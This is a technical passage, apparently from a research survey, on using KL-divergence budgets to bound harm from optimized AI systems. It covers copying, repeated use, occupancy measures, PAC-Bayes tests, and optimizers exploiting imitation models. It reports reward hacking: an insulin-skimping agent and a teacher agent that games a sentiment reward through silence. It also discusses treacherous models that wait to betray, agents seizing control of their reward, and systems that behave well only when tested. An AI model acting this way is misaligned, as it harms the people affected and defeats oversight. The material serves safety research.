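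Some of the reduction at high rates needs another explanation. At 10 nats per token the total is 2,000 nats, nearly ten times the surprisal of the typical passage, yet heavy overlap was only 9.9%. The allowance is smallest at the start, before any surplus has built up, and He and colleagues found that copying usually starts there too. A wrong word in the first line probably stops the copying in many cases. When they prompted the models with the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the output at 10 nats per token was an unrelated dream about skating in Venice. At 15 nats per token, it matched the risky model's output, including the sentence copied from the novel.

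They also compared other ways of spending the budget. For a given level of quality, copying was worse when every token had the same cap with no banking, and when generation followed the risky model until the budget ran out.

Another version of the method limits the largest density ratio at each step instead of the KL divergence. It gives each token the smaller of c · R(y) and exp(allowance) · P(y), with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The log ratios add up along the text, so with a total allowance of k nats, no sequence becomes more than e^k times as likely as under the safe model. For the 64-token passage at 3 nats per token, this limits the probability of an exact copy to about 3 in a million, compared with 94% under the KL limit. In the tests, this version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. He and colleagues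 still use KL as their main method because they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive for copyright, where courts look at overall similarity.

A budget that prevents copying may still preserve much of the risky model's ability. At 1.5 nats per token, the blend solved 48.8% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 50.6% for the risky model and 1.8% for the safe one. So if the danger is that the risky model can write working malware, this budget offers little assurance. The method also suppresses some harmless knowledge, because a rare fact that only the larger model has learned produces the same kind of divergence as a memorized sentence. As the rate rose, accuracy about obscure people recovered more slowly than accuracy about famous ones.

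### Repeated use

The chain rule also covers separate uses of a system, because n uses form one long trajectory. If each has a budget of k nats, the total is nk. When every use stays within its own budget, whatever happened before, the chance of harm on each is at most the single-use maximum q*. The chance of at least one harm is then at most

1 − (1 − q*)^n,

which is close to n · q* while that product is small. The table gives the limits for a base harm rate of one in a million.

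| Uses | Base alone | 0.001 nats per use | 1 nat per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.023% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.23% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20% | over 99.9% |

Limiting each use separately is better than limiting only the total. If ten uses share 10 nats and the system can divide them freely, the chance of at least one harm can reach 90%, compared with 63% under separate limits of 1 nat. A shared budget also allows a system with memory to behave exactly like its base throughout a trial period and use the whole budget afterwards.

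A large deployment requires very small budgets. Suppose a developer expects a million uses, the base model does harm once in a billion uses, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance of any harm. The total budget is then 0.014 nats, or about 14 billionths of a nat per use.

Repeated use may not expose the system before it does harm. The expected evidence that the system differs from its base also adds up to nk, but in the worst case nearly all of it comes from the harmful outputs. Each harmless output is slightly less likely under the system than under the base, so it is weak evidence that the two are the same.

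### Similar actions, different states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, argue that limiting how far each of an agent's actions diverges from a safe policy is often the wrong way to prevent harm. Their example is a self-driving car on a coastal road beside a cliff. A safe policy drives slowly and stays on the road, but the car's reward favours arriving quickly. Slightly raising the probability of a sharp turn towards the cliff can lead to disaster, even though the car's behaviour at any given moment looks almost the same as the safe policy's.

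Suppose the safe driver has a one-in-a-million chance of making the fatal turn each second, and the new driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The divergence is about 0.006 nats per second. Within an hour, the safe driver has a 0.36% chance of going off the cliff, and the new driver has a 97% chance.

This is consistent with the chain rule, which adds up the small divergence rate over the whole trajectory, and the limit on the crash rate depends on that total. The new driver lasts 973 seconds on average, with drives capped at an hour, so the total divergence is about 5.7 nats, easily enough to allow a crash rate of 97%.

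Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a limit on the discounted average,

(1 − γ) · E_Q[ Σ γ^t · KL( Q(· | s_t) ‖ P(· | s_t) ) ] ≤ ε,

where s_t is the state at step t, starting from t = 0, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. They prove that for any ε, however small, some environment lets a policy within the limit lose almost the whole range of true reward. In the same environment, reaching the best policy takes as large a divergence as one likes. The factor 1 − γ explains how the first part is possible. It divides the accumulated divergence by the length of the horizon, so a car that crashes early and then lies at the bottom of the cliff for a very long time has an average divergence close to zero.

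They propose comparing where the two policies spend their time. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. The safe driver spends almost no time below the cliff and the new one spends most of its time there, so their occupancy measures are far apart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures.

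The chain rule relates this measure to action divergence. Follow a trajectory, stop after each step with probability 1 − γ, and record the last state and action. The distribution of that record is the occupancy measure. The trajectory reaches step t without stopping with probability γ^t, so by the data-processing inequality the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is at most

E_Q[ Σ γ^t · KL( Q(· | s_t) ‖ P(· | s_t) ) ],

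which is the average in the limit above divided by 1 − γ. An average of 0.01 nats allows an occupancy divergence of up to 1 nat when γ is 0.99, and up to 100 nats when γ is 0.9999.

In a simulation of diabetes treatment, small changes in action built up in this way. The agent's reward included the cost of insulin, so the agent learned to give slightly less at each step. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Under the true reward, which measures patients' health, the base policy scored −72.6 thousand. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, and a KL penalty on the occupancy of states and actions gave −48.9 thousand. In a traffic simulation the two penalties did about equally well. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer who can't observe the true reward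 would have trouble finding. The occupancy penalty also requires a separately trained network to estimate the divergence, whereas the action penalty can be computed directly from the policies' probabilities.

Laidlaw and colleagues treat a chatbot's response as one action, so the two penalties are the same when the chatbot gives a single response. They expected the penalties to differ once developers trained agents over many turns or with tools.

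Occupancy suits harms that last, like a wrecked car or months of bad glucose control, but it is a poor measure for harms that are over in a moment. Suppose an agent's runs last 1,000 steps, all with equal weight, and the base publishes a secret key in one run in a million. An agent that publishes it in every run, and otherwise spends its time as the base does, spends a thousandth of its steps on the leak. The KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is about 0.013 nats, while the divergence between their trajectories is at least 13.8 nats.

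## What can be guaranteed when harm rates are known only from samples?

The calculations so far treat p, the base's harm rate, as known. Developers have to estimate it from samples, but this adds little to the permitted harm because the event bound hardly depends on p. If a million outputs from the base are all harmless, a budget of 1 nat limits the selected system's harm rate to about 10.5%, compared with 9.5% if p is known to be one in a million. Samples help much more when developers use them to test the candidate systems themselves. A PAC-Bayes bound divides the KL budget by the number of tests, and if 10,000 tests produce no harm, it can certify a harm rate below about 0.15%.

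### Putting an estimate into the event bound

Suppose a developer draws n independent outputs from the base and finds no harm. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, the developer can reject it with 95% confidence, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the general version of this method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to a language model's answers to a fixed prompt. The interval also covers samples that contain some harmful outputs.

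The next table puts the limit on p into the exact event bound, with a budget of 1 nat.

| Harmless samples from the base | 95% limit on p | Highest harm rate under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 18.2% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 10.5% |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 6.3% |

Going from a million samples to a billion lowers the final limit by only about four percentage points. With a million samples, increasing the confidence from 95% to 99.9% raises the limit only from 10.5% to 11.4%.

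Sampling the selected system Q directly takes far fewer outputs. About 27 harmless outputs from Q establish the same 10.5% limit with the same confidence, and a million establish a limit of 3 in a million. Bounding Q's harm rate from samples of the base therefore makes sense only when direct tests are impossible or untrustworthy, for example because the developer hasn't built Q yet or suspects that it behaves well only when tested. The event bound also covers a system that behaves differently under testing, provided that the budget holds in deployment.

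### Harms too rare for ordinary sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without special wording to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

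Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so they use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding to its activations a vector that makes refusals less likely. They then sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful answer that is a thousand times more likely under the unsafe version therefore gets a weight of one thousandth. Harmless answers get a weight of zero, and the average weight over all the samples is an unbiased estimate of p.

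The ideal distribution to sample from is the base restricted to its harmful outputs, since every sample would then have a weight of exactly p. Nobody can sample from it directly, so Angell and colleagues search for the mixture of the safe and unsafe models that is closest to it. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

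These are estimates rather than upper limits. If the original model produces a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never does, most runs will miss it and the estimate will be too low, with no sign of a problem. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000, and some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. They note that the method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to recognize harm. They tested it only on single responses from models that don't reason before answering.

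Even a full twentyfold reduction in the number of samples needed would tighten the event bound only a little. A million samples would be as informative as 20 million ordinary ones, which would lower the limit on Q's harm rate from 10.5% to 8.2%. A developer with access to Q's weights would learn more by applying the method to Q.

The estimates of p also depend strongly on the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A budget of 1 nat per prompt would allow harm in up to 9.5% of answers to the original and 84% of answers to the reworded version. Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately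 predict the worst risk among the rest. A developer could use the same approach to estimate how often deployment will include a prompt with a high p, if the sampled prompts resemble those that users will write.

Nazeri and colleagues bound p without needing a statistical confidence level. They search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities that the language model assigns to them. The total is a lower bound on p however badly the search performs, so it can prove that harm is possible but can't certify that it is rare.

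In one experiment, Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling of 1,000 tokens in total found no harmful answers, so the 95% interval for the harm rate p ran from zero to 26%. The search raised the lower end to about 2 in 100 trillion. A budget of 1 nat would allow a harm rate of 3.7% even if p were that low, and 93% if p were at the top of the interval. The search also found an unlikely token that was consistently among the model's ten most likely choices and led to harmful answers. An optimizer that made this token more likely would also make harm more likely.

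### When the tests cover the candidates themselves

Now suppose a developer has many candidate policies and runs each on the same n test cases. P is a distribution over policies that the developer fixes before seeing any results, and Q is one the developer chooses afterwards, usually to favour policies that did little harm. Q may then favour policies that did little harm in the tests only by luck.

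Let q(w) be the true harm rate of policy w, and q̂(w) the share of test cases on which it did harm. Averaging over policies drawn from Q gives the true rate q and the observed rate q̂. The aim is to bound q using q̂, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Consider one policy, fixed before the tests, and average exp( n · kl( q̂(w)‖q(w) ) ) over all possible test results. If i of the n tests show harm, the exponential cancels the policy's true harm rate out of the probability of that result. What remains is the probability that a coin with bias i/n lands heads exactly i times in n flips. The sum over all i is at most 2√n when n is at least 8, as Maurer (2004) proved in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*.
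2. Since P doesn't depend on the tests, the same limit holds after averaging over policies drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the tests, E_P[ exp( n · kl( q̂(w)‖q(w) ) ) ] is at most 2√n/δ.
3. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with f(w) = n · kl( q̂(w)‖q(w) ). This gives n · E_Q[ kl( q̂(w)‖q(w) ) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( 2√n/δ ).
4. The binary divergence is convex, so by Jensen's inequality kl(q̂‖q) is no larger than the average in step 3. Dividing by n finishes the proof.

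So with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl( q̂‖q ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln( 2√n/δ ) ) / n.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for every Q at once, so the developer can look at the results before choosing Q without weakening the guarantee. In "PAC-Bayes", "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the roles of P and Q, which resemble a prior and posterior, although Q need not come from Bayes' rule.

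Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, follows the same route with a simpler inequality in the first step. For a harm rate, the result is

q ≤ q̂ + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ,

for any positive λ fixed in advance. The Q that minimizes the right-hand side is again an exponential tilt of P, this time towards policies with little observed harm. This version is easier to optimize but much looser for rare harms.

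### Why the budget is divided by n

In the bound on a single output, a harmful output is the event that selection could make more likely. If that event has a probability of one in a million, its surprisal is 13.8 nats, no matter how many tests the developer runs.

In the PAC-Bayes bound, the event is a misleading set of test results. If a policy does harm in 0.5% of cases, its chance of passing 10,000 independent tests has a surprisal of about 50 nats, which rises to about 100 nats with 20,000 tests. It is therefore much harder for a selection rule with a budget of 5 nats to find a dangerous policy that looks safe than to find a harmful output, and each further test makes it harder.

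The single-output bound has no n to divide by, because we have observed nothing about Q. Sampling the base more often makes the estimate of p more precise, but it does not show which outputs the optimizer makes more likely.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test cases and the policies that Q favours do no harm on any of them. If KL(Q‖P) is 5 nats and δ is 0.01, the right-hand side of the bound is

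( 5 + ln 20,000 ) / 10,000 = 14.9/10,000 = 0.00149.

When q̂ = 0, the binary divergence is −ln(1 − q), so q is at most about 0.149%. Choosing one policy from 148 equally likely candidates requires a budget of about 5 nats, because putting all the probability on one candidate gives a divergence of ln 148 from the uniform distribution.

Of the 14.9 nats, the choice of policy accounts for 5, the 99% confidence level for 4.6, and the factor of 2√n from the proof for 5.3. If the developer had chosen a single policy before the tests, only the 4.6 nats for the confidence level would remain, and the bound on the harm rate from the same results would be 0.046%. When test cases are plentiful, reserving some to test the policy after it is chosen is therefore a good alternative.

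The number of tests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the target harm rate. With the same budget and confidence, certifying a rate of 0.1% takes about 15,000 tests with no harm observed, and certifying a rate of one in a million takes about 19 million. A larger budget, however, raises the PAC-Bayes limit only a little. A choice among a million candidates uses 13.8 nats, which is enough to make the single-output bound vacuous for a one-in-a-million harm, but with 10,000 tests it raises the PAC-Bayes limit only from 0.15% to 0.24%.

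If the tests show some harm, the developer has to invert the binary divergence numerically. For an observed rate of 0.1%, or 10 cases in 10,000, this gives an upper bound of about 0.38% on the true rate. Pinsker's inequality would give a bound of 2.8%.

The KL divergence in this example is between distributions over policies, and it may be very different from the divergence between the policies' outputs. If P gives each of two candidate policies a probability of one half, KL(Q‖P) is at most ln 2 nats, whether the two produce almost identical text or have nothing in common. So a limit on how far a language model's outputs drift during training can't simply replace KL(Q‖P) in this bound.

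For policies with many adjustable weights, KL(Q‖P) can be very large. Alquier considers a small image classifier with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1. If P is uniform and Q puts all its probability on one setting of the weights, KL(Q‖P) is about 693,000 nats. With 10,000 training images, that is 69 nats per image, and the bound is vacuous. Alquier reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first useful bounds for practical neural networks in 2017, although they were still loose. For a large language model, it is more realistic to apply the bound to a choice among a few hundred finished versions.

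### What the guarantee assumes

The developer has to choose P before seeing the test results. If the candidates were trained on the test cases, P depends on the results, and step 2 of the proof fails. It also fails when a developer finds a failure, trains a new candidate to fix it and reuses the old tests. One remedy is to split the data, use one part to construct P and compute the bound on the other.

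The bound also limits an average over policies drawn from Q. An average harm rate of 0.15% could mean that every policy does harm in 0.15% of cases, or that 0.15% of the policies always do harm and the rest never do. The distinction doesn't matter if Q puts all its probability on one policy. If the developer draws one policy at random from Q and deploys it everywhere, Alquier gives a version of the bound for that single policy. It replaces KL(Q‖P), which is the average log ratio of Q to P, with the log ratio at the drawn policy, which can be much larger.

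The remaining assumption is that test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as deployment cases. It fails if users behave differently from the testers or if a policy can recognize a test. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) relaxes it by allowing the deployment distribution to differ from the test distribution by a limited KL divergence. The method first bounds the harm rate under the test distribution, then uses the event bound to extend that result to the deployment distribution.

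This second step brings back the weakness of the single-output bound. In the worked example, a shift of 0.01 nats between test and deployment cases raises the certified limit from 0.15% to 0.97%, and a shift of 1 nat raises it to 24%. The budget for the shift isn't divided by n, because more samples from the test distribution don't show what happens under the deployment distribution.

### Guarantees for robots

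Majumdar and colleagues used PAC-Bayes bounds to train robots to work in new environments. Each test case is an environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles, and the harm is a failure, such as a collision. Their training method minimizes the observed failure rate plus a term that grows with KL(Q‖P), so Q stays close to P unless moving away lowers the failure rate by more than it raises that term. Training uses the version of the bound based on Pinsker's inequality, which is easier to optimize, but the final guarantee comes from the exact inversion.

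In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to drive between cylinders using a distance sensor. The researchers prepared 50 steering policies and gave them equal probability under P. They compared the success rate guaranteed with 99% confidence to the actual rate in 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
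| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The guarantee was already useful with 100 environments and came within about 1.3 percentage points of the measured rate with 10,000. Failures were common in this task, so a few hundred environments provided plenty of information about them.

The method also worked for a neural network controlling a simulated robot arm. P and Q were normal distributions over the weights of the network's last layers, which keeps the divergence finite. Training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new objects, and the arm picked up 82.0% of 1,000 objects it had not seen. The same network trained without the KL term succeeded on about 78%, so the term seems to have improved performance as well as providing a guarantee.

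Training a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guarantee of 88.6%. The drone then completed 18 of 20 real flights. This is encouraging, but 20 flights are too few to confirm the guarantee, which strictly applies only to environments like the simulated ones.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the extension to changed environments by making the obstacles larger, which produced a shift of about 0.08 nats. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, while the measured rate in the changed environments was about 91.8%. Most of that gap arises because the guarantee must hold for every shift of that size, including ones that lower the success rate much more than larger obstacles do.

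### Counting only the information that selection uses

KL(Q‖P) charges the developer for any move away from P, even one that has nothing to do with luck in the tests. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure the effect of luck more directly. They consider an analyst who computes many estimates from a dataset and reports one of them after looking at the results. Write φ for the list of estimates, μ for their true values and T for the analyst's choice. If the error in each estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

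| E[ φ_T − μ_T ] | ≤ σ√( 2 · I(T; φ) ).

Here I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. It equals the KL divergence between the distribution of the estimates given a particular choice and their overall distribution, averaged over the choices. The formula is the earlier bound for thin-tailed harm, σ√(2k), with mutual information in place of the budget k. When each estimate is an average over n test cases and σ describes a single case, the information is again divided by n, and the bound becomes σ√(2I/n).

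If the choice is independent of the estimates, the mutual information is zero and so is the bias. A developer who picks the fastest of 148 candidates can therefore trust its observed harm rate, if the speed measurements carry no information about sampling error in the harm tests. If the developer instead picks the candidate with the lowest observed harm rate, the mutual information is at most ln 148, or about 5 nats. With 10,000 tests and σ = 1/2, the observed rate is then at most 1.6 percentage points too low on average.

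Choosing partly at random reduces the bias. Russo and Zou show that choosing at random from the best m₀ of m candidates limits the mutual information to ln(m/m₀) when all the candidates are equally likely to rank highly. Choosing from the best 15 of 148 would lower the limit on the bias from 1.6 points to 1.1. A quantilizer's divergence has the same formula, where m₀/m is the fraction it samples from.

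For rare harms, though, an error of 1.1 points is far too large, and the PAC-Bayes limit of 0.15% is much more useful. Russo and Zou's bound also holds only on average over possible datasets, so it gives no confidence level for the one the developer has. Its advantage is that it covers any selection process, including several rounds of testing and revision, but the developer must then bound how much information about the test results influenced those revisions.

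## Does the guarantee survive if the base only imitates a trusted source?

The guarantee survives only in part. The bounds hold for any base distribution, but they depend on that base's own harm rate. When the base is a model trained to imitate trusted people, its harm rate can be far higher than theirs, especially in situations the training data never covered. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer can exploit this in an idealized imitator, and that the KL divergence required hardly depends on how much data the imitator learned from. They also describe a more cautious imitator that would restore the guarantee, but they leave open how to build one in practice.

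### Why two small divergences don't add up

Let D be the distribution of the trusted people's outputs. Training fits the base P to examples of those outputs, which makes KL(D‖P) small. The budget keeps KL(Q‖P) small, where Q is the selected distribution. For the people's safety record to apply to Q, KL(Q‖D) must also be small.

Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the selected system Q can be close to the base P, and P close to the trusted people D, while Q is far from D. Cohen and colleagues show this with a two-outcome example. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, while the base and the selected system both take it 0.5% of the time. KL(Q‖P) is zero because Q and P are identical, and KL(D‖P) is only about 0.005 nats. But KL(Q‖D) is infinite, because the action has positive probability under Q and zero probability under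 D.

The two small divergences give only a weak bound on harm, because KL(D‖P) has its arguments in the unsafe order. With an imitation error of 0.01 nats and a selection budget of 1 nat, the harm rate can reach about 36% even if the people never do harm. Imitation error also adds up over an output, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, which puts no useful limit on the base's harm rate.

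Developers can't easily measure KL(Q‖D) instead, because that requires knowing how likely the people would have been to produce each of Q's outputs. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations only allow an estimate of KL(D‖Q).

### What an imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect a real gap between the base and the trusted people it imitates. They study a Bayesian imitator, which combines many models of how these people choose their actions. Each model starts with a prior weight. After every observed action, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability its model gave to that action, then rescales the weights. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

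The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method from algorithmic information theory. Its models are all the programs that can make such predictions, and a program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs start with more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces or recognizes it. An event such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House" is simple in this sense if a short program can recognize it from the history so far.

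The theorem concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. Let U be the utility function that the optimizer maximizes, and let v be any target below the highest expected utility it could reach. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions. Write a second program that copies the first until E happens, then searches for a policy with expected utility above v and follows it.
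2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, which cover descriptions of U, E and the target, plus a constant for the search procedure. Its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. This holds for every program in the mixture. When E happens, the programs that switch to the optimizing policy therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
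5. So the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it. No log ratio exceeds Δ · ln 2 nats, and neither does the KL divergence.

(Cohen and colleagues divide by log 2 where the conversion to nats requires multiplying by it. Their bound is looser but still true.)

The theorem effectively sets a minimum for p in new situations. If the optimizing policy is certain to do harm, the base's harm rate after E is at least 2^(−Δ), even if the people would never act that way. If Δ is 20 bits, that minimum is about one in a million, and a budget of 13.9 nats lets the system switch every time.

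Cohen and colleagues call the constant small but give no figure, and a program that includes a search procedure may well need more than 20 bits. If Δ is 500 bits, switching on every run takes up to 347 nats. But with the coin-flip construction from the section on rare catastrophes, a budget of 1 nat still allows the system to switch in about one run in 350.

The policy in the theorem has high utility, and we can conclude that it is dangerous if we also assume that near-maximal utility requires dangerous behaviour. For example, an agent might be able to guarantee itself maximal reward only by taking control of the process that assigns the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this fairly plausible for agents acting in the real world.

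### Why more training data hardly helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because more events have already happened, so the remaining unprecedented ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month.

This improvement is extremely slow. The complexity of the simplest event yet to occur provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a future time step T is an event that has not yet occurred, and some enormous values of T, such as a 1 followed by a million zeros, have very short descriptions.

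The optimizer can also wait for a convenient event, because imitating the base until then uses none of the budget. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and Cohen and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their negative results. They defend Solomonoff induction as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate its preference for short programs. If so, better imitators could come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. But the theorem doesn't show how much probability a trained network assigns to these sudden switches.

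An imitator that nobody optimizes is a different case. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor imitator. This is compatible with the theorem, because a switch with a probability of 2^(−500) will almost certainly never occur by chance, but an optimizer can make it far more likely.

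### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. A reinforcement-learning agent with Mixtral as its base continued a conversation as the teacher, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent then received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

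They first tried a constant penalty per token, as is usual in training language models. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they built the limit into the agent's architecture, which held the divergence over a whole episode to a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

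With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each. Empty turns are short, so many of these rewards fit into one episode, and the agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to change the spacing or make silence certain, but they still used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

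GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side, with margins of error of up to about 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. base | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. base | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

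Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. The researchers advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

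They also argue that the 10-nat agents moved more than 10 nats away from the human data. It takes 10 nats to make a behaviour certain if its original probability is one in 22,026, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly fails to respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." But this calculation assumes that the agent falls silent in every conversation. If it falls silent in half of them, the human rate would have to be below about 5 in ten billion to support the same conclusion, and intuition is unreliable for rates that low.

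The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern with a modest, one-time increase in KL divergence. It doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple whether or not it is optimal. Silence is also only mildly harmful, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

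### An imitator that underestimates

The proposed remedy replaces the base with a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator ranks its models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the trusted person to choose.

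In one toy example, an imitator recommends restaurants to a travel agency's clients. At one point, the remaining models give a particular recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator chooses it with the lowest of these, 11%.

Suppose one of the models describes the trusted person exactly and started with a prior weight of w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this model stays among those kept forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. If P is this pessimistic base, P(y) ≤ D(y) for every output y, so

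ln( Q(y)/P(y) ) ≥ ln( Q(y)/D(y) ).

Averaging over Q's outputs gives KL(Q‖P) ≥ KL(Q‖D). Any system within k nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within k nats of the trusted person, so it cannot do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

This restores the original guarantee, including its weakness for rare harms, so the remedy works best for harms that the person would never cause.

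### What the caution costs

A system that always acts may be unable to stay within the KL budget, because the pessimistic probabilities can add up to less than 1. If they add up to s, the system's divergence at that step is at least ln(1/s). Even at s = 0.99, the minimum comes to about 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, ideally by asking a person for help.

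The requests become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an infinite run, the expected total is finite. It is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. The number of requests can still grow without limit. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the person would get about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

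The restaurant example went much better than this bound guarantees. The imitator had about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theoretical limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of that length.

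The guarantee also depends on having an exact model of the person among the candidates and choosing α well below its prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the first condition is often unrealistic, and they have no general method for choosing α that way.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the method on the Alignment Forum. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the prior might give more weight to the wrong models. A treacherous model imitates the person until it has a good opportunity to do harm. If describing the person takes 100 bits more than describing such a model, the treacherous model starts with 2^100 times as much weight, and an overhead proportional to that ratio would be unworkable. Michael Cohen replied that the treacherous model should be more complex, because it has to compute both what the person would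 do and when to betray them. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a rule for asking for help only when the treacherous models could change the answer. Christiano agreed that this settled how many requests a predictable person would get, but not how large the ratio is or how much computation the method needs. The disagreement matters for the theorem because the programs in its proof also imitate the person until a chosen moment.

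Another drawback is lost ability. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another argued that people can often judge results they couldn't achieve themselves, and could, for example, reward a cure for malaria without understanding every step towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept the limitation and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

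### Agreement between several models

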